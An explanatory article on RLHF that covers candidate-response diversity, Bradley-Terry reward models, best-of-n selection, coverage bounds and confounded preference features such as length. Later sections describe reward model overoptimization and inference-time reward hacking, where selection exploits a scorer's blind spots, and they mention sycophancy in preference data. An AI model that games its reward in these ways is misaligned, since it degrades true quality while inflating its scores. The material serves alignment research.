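# Generating diverse candidate responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback

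## What several responses to one prompt are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model answers the same prompt several times, people say which answer they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Developers apply RLHF late, after a model has learned language and most of its knowledge from a very large body of text. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats it as the main part of one of three kinds of training that turn such a model into a usable assistant. The other two are imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

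The method is older than chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train game-playing programs and simulated robots on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, such as a backflip. A rater (a person who compares or scores outputs) watched two clips, each a second or two long, and said which looked better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the new behaviours they tried. With language models, raters compare pieces of text instead of clips.

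### One round of training

Suppose the prompt is "How can I get better at public speaking?" The model that answers it has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate good answers that people wrote to a range of prompts. Researchers call this model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over all the responses it could give. It produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random from the likely tokens, so four runs on this prompt will generally give four different texts. Each text is a candidate response, and the four together are the candidate set.

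A rater reads the candidates and picks the best one. After collecting thousands of these choices across many prompts, the developers train a reward model to predict them. The reward model is a second neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned policy with a new last layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. A higher number means raters are more likely to prefer the response.

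Then comes the update of the policy. The policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in the early work, proximal policy optimization or PPO) shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Raters play no part in this step. The algorithm doesn't maximise the bare reward $r$, though. It maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

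$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores may mean very little for other responses.

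The round can then repeat with candidates from the updated policy. In one phase of their work for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this roughly once a week.

### Why raters compare

Raters could write the ideal answer themselves, as they do for supervised fine-tuning, but writing good advice on public speaking, for example, takes knowledge and time. According to Lambert, one of the core intuitions behind RLHF is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Another problem with imitation, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, is that the usual objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. A rater who compares two answers will usually mind the serious error much more.

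Raters could also score each answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried this early on in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently on an absolute scale. Their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about video clips, at least in some of their domains.

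The drawback is that a comparison only ranks responses relative to each other. As Lambert notes, the "chosen" answer is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. A model can still learn from such a choice, but it can't learn that raters would have preferred an answer they weren't shown.

### From choices to scores

The usual tool for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

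$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving an estimate of who will win.

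The reward model is trained with this formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. Adding ten points to both rewards would leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and developers have to set one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

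Bai and colleagues checked the formula's predictions against raters' choices that their reward model hadn't seen. The fit was very good when they trained the model on comparisons of helpfulness alone, but the model was slightly underconfident when they mixed in comparisons of harmfulness. The formula is less accurate when the gap is large, because it implies that raters then hardly ever err. People make mistakes at some constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

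*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair contains two responses to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". DPO replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's log-probabilities, measured relative to those of the starting model, so training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

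### Two jobs for one set

A set of candidate responses has two uses. Raters give their preferences among the candidates, and these preferences train the reward model (or the policy itself, under DPO). Developers can also pick the best response from the set. The standard method is best-of-n, in which they generate n responses to a prompt, score them all, usually with a reward model, and keep the highest-scoring one. Many papers call this rejection sampling, although Lambert uses that name for a training method in which developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected responses.

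Best-of-n can improve the response a user sees without changing the policy, and the size of the improvement depends on how much the candidates vary in quality. It can also be used when collecting human ratings. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues generated a batch of responses, most often 16, and used a reward model to choose the one that the rater would see.

Here is a candidate set for the public-speaking question that serves neither purpose well:

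- "Practise as often as you can. The more you speak, the easier it gets."
- "Regular practice is the best way to improve, ideally in front of friends."
- "Rehearse your talk several times before you give it. Practice makes perfect!"
- "Keep practising. Confidence comes with repetition."

The wording varies and the advice doesn't. A rater can still choose, and might go for the second answer because it mentions friends, but no choice among these four could reveal whether the person asking would rather have an exercise, a plan or some reassurance. Best-of-n fares no better, since whichever answer scores highest, the user hears "practise". A set like this, whose members hardly differ in the respects that matter to the people judging them, is a narrow set. Four other answers to the same question might run:

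- *An exercise.* "Record yourself giving a three-minute talk. Watch it once with the sound off, then listen without the picture, and fix one thing each time."
- *Reassurance.* "Nerves are normal, and they do fade. Start somewhere that feels safe, like asking one question in a meeting, and build up from there."
- *A blunt tip.* "Say less. Pick one point and cut everything that doesn't serve it."
- *A plan.* A page-long programme for six weeks, with a speaking club, a weekly talk, and notes on breathing, structure and handling questions.

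These responses differ in advice, depth and tone. Lambert argues that RLHF's effect is clearest in style, and illustrates this with a question similar to this one, from somebody panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress before giving similar advice.

The opposite of a varied set is one in which all the responses are identical, which can easily happen when a question has one short factual answer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, observe that a pair of identical responses gives the reward model nothing to learn from and still takes a rater's time.

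### What the early projects showed their raters

The first projects to apply RLHF to language models showed raters quite different sets of responses, often for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose the best of four. A rater has to read the prompt however many responses follow it, so showing four makes better use of that reading time than showing two. For most of their training data, all four came from a single model, so raters often had to choose between similar texts. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of these four-way choices when judging sentiment and summaries of Reddit posts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

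Stiennon and colleagues went down to two summaries at a time the following year and drew them from more places: the current policy, the initial policy, various baseline systems and the summaries that the Reddit users had written for their own posts. Their published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which the researchers put down to careful training and supervision of the raters. (The figure looks much better than the 60% in the earlier project, but a coin flip already gets half of all pairs right.)

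*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that came before ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, the team had raters rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less computation. This suggests that 36 pairs from one ranking are much less informative than 36 pairs from different prompts.

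Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons during live conversations. The rater typed a message, saw two responses, chose one, and continued from there. A typical conversation included about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, the rater chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, the rater tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The two responses could come from the same model or from different models. Late in the project, the team often ran several models at once, partly to measure progress and partly because they thought this might make the data more varied.

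### Raters and judge models in 2026

People judged the responses in all four of those projects. A judge model, which is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a rater, can now do the same work at much lower cost, but it too can judge only the candidates it gets. Some pipelines use both. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the responses first and throw out the pairs that looked uninformative, nearly 60% of them, before people labelled the rest.

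Lambert reports that by 2026 many newer and smaller teams used no human data and relied instead on AI feedback or on reward models that others had already trained. Cost is a large part of the reason, since he puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. Some prompts require neither a person nor a judge model, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Lambert says it is unknown how the developers of the leading models divide the work between raters and judge models.

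## How spread among the candidates affects the best one

If candidate quality follows a normal distribution and selection is free of errors, a short calculation shows how much the best candidate improves as quality varies more among the candidates. Neither condition holds exactly. Selection errors matter more than departures from a normal distribution, because they can make the candidate chosen from a large set worse than the one chosen from a small set.

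### The best of n draws

Suppose each response has a single quality score, and the scores of the policy's responses to one prompt are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the within-prompt spread. Differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect $\sigma$, because a harder prompt lowers all its candidates' scores equally and leaves the gap between the best and the average unchanged.

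Each candidate's quality is then $\mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Multiplying by $\sigma$ and adding $\mu$ doesn't change which candidate comes first, so the expected quality of the best of $n$ is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma\, e(n)$$

where $e(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws.

For two draws, $e(n)$ takes a few lines. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two standard normal draws is zero in expectation. Their difference is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the expected distance $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. For larger sets, let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that one draw falls below $z$. All $n$ draws fall below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^n$, and differentiating this gives the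 density of the maximum:

$$e(n) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Numerical integration gives $e(4) = 1.03$ and $e(16) = 1.77$. The best of four responses is therefore about one standard deviation better than the average response, and the best of 16 is less than two standard deviations better.

Returns to sampling fall off quickly. Doubling the gain from four draws takes 32 draws, and doubling it again takes more than 30,000. The gain is proportional to the spread, however. With a spread of 1.0, four draws give a gain of 1.03. With a narrower policy whose spread is 0.3, the same gain requires an $e(n)$ of 3.43, which takes about 2,000 draws, or 500 times as many.

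### Variety on the wrong side

Real quality scores aren't exactly normally distributed. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) chose four prompts without seeing the scores, sampled 8,192 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones (skewness between −0.22 and −0.75). The most skewed was for a request for motivational story topics. Because the upper tail is short, the formula will probably overestimate the best score in large sets.

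Because of this lopsidedness, a high standard deviation can also mislead. Suppose four candidates have qualities of 5, 5, 6 and 6. Replacing one 5 with a 1 and one 6 with a 2 raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 2.1, but the best candidate is still a 6. Variety doesn't raise the maximum unless it adds better responses, so differences in wording, or in anything else that doesn't affect quality, don't help. The formula rewards spread because a wider normal curve extends upwards as much as downwards, which doesn't happen when a developer merely adds bad answers.

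### Paying for spread with average quality

Changes that make responses more varied often make the average response worse. A higher temperature, for example, makes unlikely tokens more probable, and many unlikely tokens are mistakes. According to the formula, the best candidate improves only if the added spread times $e(n)$ exceeds the fall in the mean.

Say that a change raises the spread from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the mean by 0.2. The expected best candidate, measured from the old mean, moves as follows:

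| Candidates | Spread 0.5, mean 0 | Spread 0.8, mean −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.21 |

The change makes the best response slightly worse on average with two candidates and clearly better with four. It breaks even at an $e(n)$ of 0.67, so three candidates are enough for it to help. The right level of variety for a policy therefore depends on how many candidates it generates. A setting that suits the 16 responses in Bai and colleagues' batches could be a poor choice for the pairs that Stiennon and colleagues showed their raters, and a worse one for a chatbot that generates a single answer. Standard RLHF training also optimizes the average response, although some newer methods optimize the best of several.

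### Rare kinds of response

A standard deviation says little about a response that is rare and very good. Suppose the policy answers the public-speaking question with a concrete exercise 4% of the time, and that the person asking would much prefer one. Whether best-of-n helps depends mostly on whether an exercise turns up at all. Each draw misses with probability 0.96, so four draws all miss with probability $0.96^4$, or 85%. In general, for a kind of response with probability $p$:

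$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a policy gives an exercise 4% of the time, only 15% of sets of four responses contain one. A set needs 23 draws before the chance passes 60%, and 74 before it reaches 95%. The alternative is to make that kind of response more common. If the policy gave an exercise 20% of the time, four draws would have a 59% chance of including one, nearly as good as 23 draws at 4%. The same applies to any kind of response that matters to the people judging, whether it is defined by format, a line of advice or the human values expressed.

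The normal formula handles such cases badly. If the exercise has a quality of 3 and every other response has a quality of 0, with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.59, the formula predicts 0.73 for the best of four, but the true value is 0.45. For the best of 64, it predicts 1.50, but the true value is 2.78 because 64 responses very likely include an exercise. A developer who expected the steady gains predicted by the formula would stop sampling too early.

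In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that coverage, in a closely related sense, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. They compare the model with an ideal policy for some task. The model's coverage is worse when a larger share of responses are ones the ideal policy gives far more often than the model does.

The sufficiency result is that when this share is small, enough draws bring best-of-n close to the ideal policy. Suppose 5% of the ideal policy's responses are more than 100 times rarer under the model than under the ideal policy. With 922 draws, best-of-n comes within 6 percentage points of the ideal policy's success rate. Five of those points allow for the responses it may never find, and one allows for bad luck. The number of draws must be several times 100 because 100 draws would often miss a response that appears once in 100.

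The necessity result is that for any model, any ideal policy and any number of draws $n$, there is some right-or-wrong task on which best-of-n succeeds less often than the ideal policy. The gap in success rate is at least half the share of the ideal policy's responses that are at least $2n$ times rarer under the model. The proof uses a task where only those rare responses are correct, so $n$ draws succeed at most half as often as the ideal policy. This is a worst case. The problem would not arise on a task where common responses are also correct, and people's preferences usually allow more than one good answer. Both results also assume selection by the true measure of success, which RLHF never has.

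Developers can't infer coverage from the usual training loss. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, the models' overall fit to the data kept improving while their coverage sometimes got worse. For large $n$, coverage was a better predictor than fit of whether best-of-n would find a correct path.

### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses that users see. It can't produce a response that the policy couldn't already produce, and it makes no response more than $n$ times as probable as before. Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over responses from the new distribution. The penalty in RLHF training contains the same log ratio.

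If no two draws ever tie, the divergence depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 1.84 for $n = 16$, with natural logarithms. Many papers use this as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is really an upper bound, and that the truth can be much lower when responses repeat. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can do no more than return the good one every time, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never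 exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ becomes. The bound is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to give the same response twice in $n$ draws. A policy that keeps repeating itself moves less than the formula suggests, because it has little room to move.

| Draws | Gain in units of spread | Bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67% |
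| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column comes from another result by Beirami and colleagues. The win rate is how often the selected response beats a single fresh draw from the policy, and it can't exceed $n/(n+1)$. Each of the $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the fresh one is highest with probability $1/(n+1)$.

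That argument doesn't depend on spread. Best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons whether the candidates differ greatly in quality or only slightly, as long as the scorer can still rank them. A high win rate is therefore no evidence that the candidates varied enough to be useful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer win rate to expected reward as a measure. They argue that developers train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons, and that in many settings the expected true reward may have no clear meaning. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic in this section, which assumes that quality has a scale. But the size of the improvement matters when deciding how much variety is worthwhile, and win rate doesn't measure it.

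### Selecting with an imperfect scorer

Everything so far assumes that the best candidate wins. In practice a reward model or judge model picks the winner, and its scores follow quality only loosely. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality among responses to one prompt. If the two are jointly normal, a response whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality only $r$ standard deviations above average. The winner's score is $e(n)$ standard deviations above average, so the expected gain in quality is

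$$r\,\sigma\,e(n)$$

An imperfect scorer gives a fraction $r$ of the gain that a perfect one would. With $r = 0.6$, choosing the top-scored of four candidates gains 0.62 standard deviations instead of 1.03.

Selection raises the scores much more than it raises true quality. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, the gain in quality is only $r^2$ of the gain in score, which is 36% when $r$ is 0.6. In that case, a developer who tracks only the reward model's scores will overestimate the benefit of selection almost threefold.

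A weak scorer also makes it less worthwhile to trade average quality for spread. In the earlier example with four candidates, widening the spread from 0.5 to 0.8 was worthwhile even though it lowered average quality by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6 it no longer is, because the wider set yields 0.29 and the narrower one 0.31. But the correlation may itself improve, since errors of a given size do less damage when the candidates are further apart. If the noise stays the same while the spread widens, the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.77, and the wider set is again better, at 0.43 against 0.31. The benefit of a wider spread therefore depends heavily on whether the scorer is as accurate on the added responses as it was on the old ones.

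There is reason to doubt the normal assumption. It implies that more draws can only help, however poor the scorer, as long as $r$ is positive, but experiments show that more draws can hurt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiments at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 generation, and reported them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected responses with those, and checked how the gold model scored the selected responses.

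The gold score first rose with $n$ and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The team chose this form using sets of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for sets of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance.

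Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and attribute it to two effects. The first is ordinary noise, which lets some responses score highest by luck. This shrinks the gain by the fraction above but can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second effect, the reward model's behaviour on responses unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may score an absurdly long answer very highly, and a large enough set of candidates will contain one.

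The coverage formula applies to these flaws as it does to good responses. A type of response that the scorer badly overrates, and that the policy gives once in 1,000 draws, appears in 0.4% of sets of four and 63% of sets of 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point in general terms, but adds that the distance from the policy doesn't determine the harm. A scorer that adds the same bonus to every response misjudges them all but still picks the right winner from a set of any size. A scorer with one serious blind spot close to the policy's usual behaviour can do damage after very little selection.

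*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A developer can find out which of these applies only by checking true quality.

### Recent results on scorers and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model gets worse once $n$ passes a threshold. They also prove that every selection method, however much computing power it uses, has an unavoidable worst-case shortfall. This shortfall can grow with the square root of the product of the reward model's mean squared error and a measure of how rare the ideal responses are under the policy. If the ideal responses become 100 times rarer and the reward model stays the same, the shortfall becomes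 ten times larger.

A reward model's mean squared error is averaged over the responses the policy usually produces, so the model can badly misjudge a rare kind of response and still look accurate. Searching a very large set of candidates for a rare good answer therefore relies on the reward model where its average accuracy is least informative. Making good answers more common in the policy's output avoids part of this problem, because fewer samples are needed to find one and errors on those answers count for more in the average.

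Huang and colleagues found the predicted decline on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems whose answers a program can check. When a publicly available reward model selected the response, accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew. Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly selection can favour a response relative to its probability under the policy, and its accuracy did not decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, and steady improvement with another pessimistic method. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant of best-of-n and prove that it avoids the decline when performance is measured by win rate. These methods let a developer use larger sets safely, but they can't supply good responses that the policy never generated.

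Some methods score a response while the model is still writing it, and their scoring errors can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which a scorer slightly overrates one of two equally good options at every step. The distortion in the finished responses grows with the square root of their length, so a 1% error becomes serious after about 10,000 steps. Best-of-n avoids this particular problem when it scores only complete responses.

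Aouad and colleagues bring spread, selection and the amount of preference data into one bound. They treat training as choosing among independent normal draws with the help of $M$ comparisons, and prove that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection buys nothing further, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. More data raises that ceiling very slowly. To double it through data alone, a developer would need to raise the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. Doubling the spread doubles it at once.

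Their experiments support the part about data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by the 70-billion-parameter model, and for each one found the best result over sets of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain for that model. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models. The trend also held when noise flipped a third of the labels. But the experiments did not vary the spread, and no people judged the responses. The result that the gain grows in proportion to the spread still assumes normal draws, which real candidates resemble only roughly.

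## Which differences between candidates teach something

When a rater prefers one response to another, the choice is evidence only about the ways they differ. A wide spread in quality helps best-of-n but isn't enough for learning, because a good response usually differs from a bad one in many ways, and training has to separate the differences that mattered to the rater from the rest.

### How much one comparison reveals

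The Bradley-Terry model gives a formula for how much a difference between candidates teaches if the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and its number of factual errors. Training has to estimate the weights. The last layer of a reward model also computes a weighted sum, although its features are thousands of unnamed numbers that the network computes from the text.

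Take a single feature with weight $w$, and let $d$ be the difference in that feature between responses A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is $p = \sigma(wd)$. Write $y = 1$ if the rater picks A and $y = 0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $d(y-p)$. At the true weight this slope averages zero. Its variance, which statisticians call the Fisher information, is

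$$I = d^2\,p(1-p)$$

After $N$ such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly $1/\sqrt{NI}$, so more information per comparison means fewer comparisons for the same precision. If the feature doesn't vary within the pair, $d$ and the information are both zero, and showing the pair to more raters doesn't improve the estimate of the feature's weight.

The two factors in the formula pull in opposite directions. A larger difference raises $d^2$ but makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers $p(1-p)$. With a weight of 1, the balance works out as follows:

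| Difference $d$ | Better response wins | Information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,100 |

We learn little about the weight from near-identical pairs, because the choice is close to a coin flip whatever the weight is. The same is true of lopsided pairs, because the result is known in advance. We learn the most from pairs with a difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 11 times out of 12.

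These figures assume that raters err only as often as the formula implies. If they also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information at a difference of 0.5 falls only from 0.06 to 0.05. At a difference of 6 it falls from 0.09 to 0.004, because nearly all choices of the worse response now come from inattention. The peak moves down to a difference of about 2.

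With several features, $d$ becomes a list of differences $\Delta$, and the information becomes a matrix, $p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$. A feature with the same value in both responses contributes a row and a column of zeros. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note more generally in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that comparisons can identify only combinations of weights that affect differences in reward. Each pair gives information about only one combination, so estimating ten weights takes at least ten pairs with linearly independent differences.

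Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend comparing responses that differ greatly but are still hard to choose between. Such pairs are possible because responses differ in several features. One answer might be more accurate and the other much clearer, and if raters are split between them, their choices show how much they value accuracy relative to clarity. Shen and colleagues liken a pair with an obvious winner to a match between a world chess champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

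### Content, style and quality

The formula treats all features alike, but people weigh some differently from others. Candidates can differ in content, style and overall quality. Content includes what a response claims or advises, the stance it takes and whether it is correct. Style includes length, format, tone and hedging. Overall quality is a judgement of how well content and style together serve the person who asked.

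The blunt tip about public speaking was "Say less. Pick one point and cut everything that doesn't serve it." It differs mainly in content from "Learn it by heart. Recite it daily until you never need notes", since the tone and length are about the same. It differs mainly in style from "You might find it helps to say a little less, and perhaps to choose the one point you care about most". The six-week plan differs in quality from a copy that breaks off in week four and schedules the breathing exercises twice. Nearly everyone would prefer the intact plan, but people could reasonably disagree about the other two pairs.

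The boundary between content and style isn't sharp. A hedge such as "might" can be polite, or it can indicate that the evidence is weak. Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses five categories (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness) and counts clarity and conciseness as style. It uses a language model to infer which of these led raters to each choice. The inference is a guess, because several explanations may fit the same choice.

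A difference between candidates is wanted if the model should learn to prefer one side of it, and unwanted if the model should ignore it. Differences in correctness are almost always wanted. Whether a difference in style is wanted depends on the prompt. A lawyer who asks for a definition of armed robbery needs two precise sentences, while somebody explaining it to teenagers at a safety workshop needs a longer, conversational answer with examples. Length and tone are part of what each of them asked for, so those differences are wanted. If the longer answer only repeats itself, its length is an unwanted difference.

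*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. It calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies similar reasoning to mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be terse or run to nearly 500 words. The aim there is for length not to affect the reward among equally correct answers, and in particular for wordiness not to lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Scores can still correlate with length across all responses, since longer answers may deserve higher scores on average for containing more.

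Raters' choices don't always show which differences a reward model should learn. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to be worse on safety-critical criteria. A reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would tend to favor answers that are worse on safety, which its developers don't want.

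### When two differences always come together

Suppose the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, which happens easily because a longer answer has room for more facts. If raters mostly choose that answer, their choices could reflect a preference for accuracy, for length, or for any mix of the two. Statisticians call this confounding, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't resolve it.

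Pairs in which length varies independently of accuracy do solve this problem. The table below gives the probability that raters choose the first answer in each of four pairs, depending on whether they care about accuracy, length or both. Being more accurate and being longer each count as a difference of 1. The weights on accuracy and length are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1.

| Pair | First answer compared with the second | Only accuracy matters | Only length matters | Both matter equally |
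|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More accurate, longer | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | More accurate, same length | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | Equally accurate, longer | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | More accurate, shorter | 88% | 12% | 50% |

Choices on pair 1 reveal the sum of the two weights, and choices on pair 4 reveal the difference between them, so the two pairs together determine both weights. Each percentage describes many choices, so a developer would need many pairs of each type. A few hundred pairs like pair 4 would be enough to estimate the difference, which even a million pairs like pair 1 could not reveal.

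Confounding is usually partial. If the differences in accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs, estimating either weight takes about five times as many comparisons as with no correlation. (The factor is $1/(1-0.9^2)$, which is exact for linear regression and approximate here.) At a correlation of 0.5, the factor is only 1.3. Large datasets can therefore separate most features. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fitted the effects of 24 features to 15,000 comparisons and found that most of the estimates were nearly independent. The exceptions were two measures of agreement with the user, one explicit and one implicit. A higher estimate for one meant a lower estimate for the other, so neither was reliable by itself.

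Developers who generate their own candidates can produce pairs that their existing data lacks. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate two kinds of pair. In the first, they add or remove filler and repetition so that the responses differ in length but have the same meaning. A classifier checks that the meaning has been preserved. In the second, the responses differ in factuality or detail but fall within the same length band, out of five.

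Kim and colleagues also use the rewritten responses to diagnose length bias. If a reward model scores A above B, they change the length of A or B without changing its content and score the pair again. When more than half of these changes reverse the ranking, they attribute the original preference to length bias. They then shorten the longer response, relabel the pair in favour of the other response, and retrain the model on it. Relabelling assumes that length was an unwanted difference in that pair. If a rater had preferred the longer answer for its length, the new label would wrongly record a preference for the shorter one.

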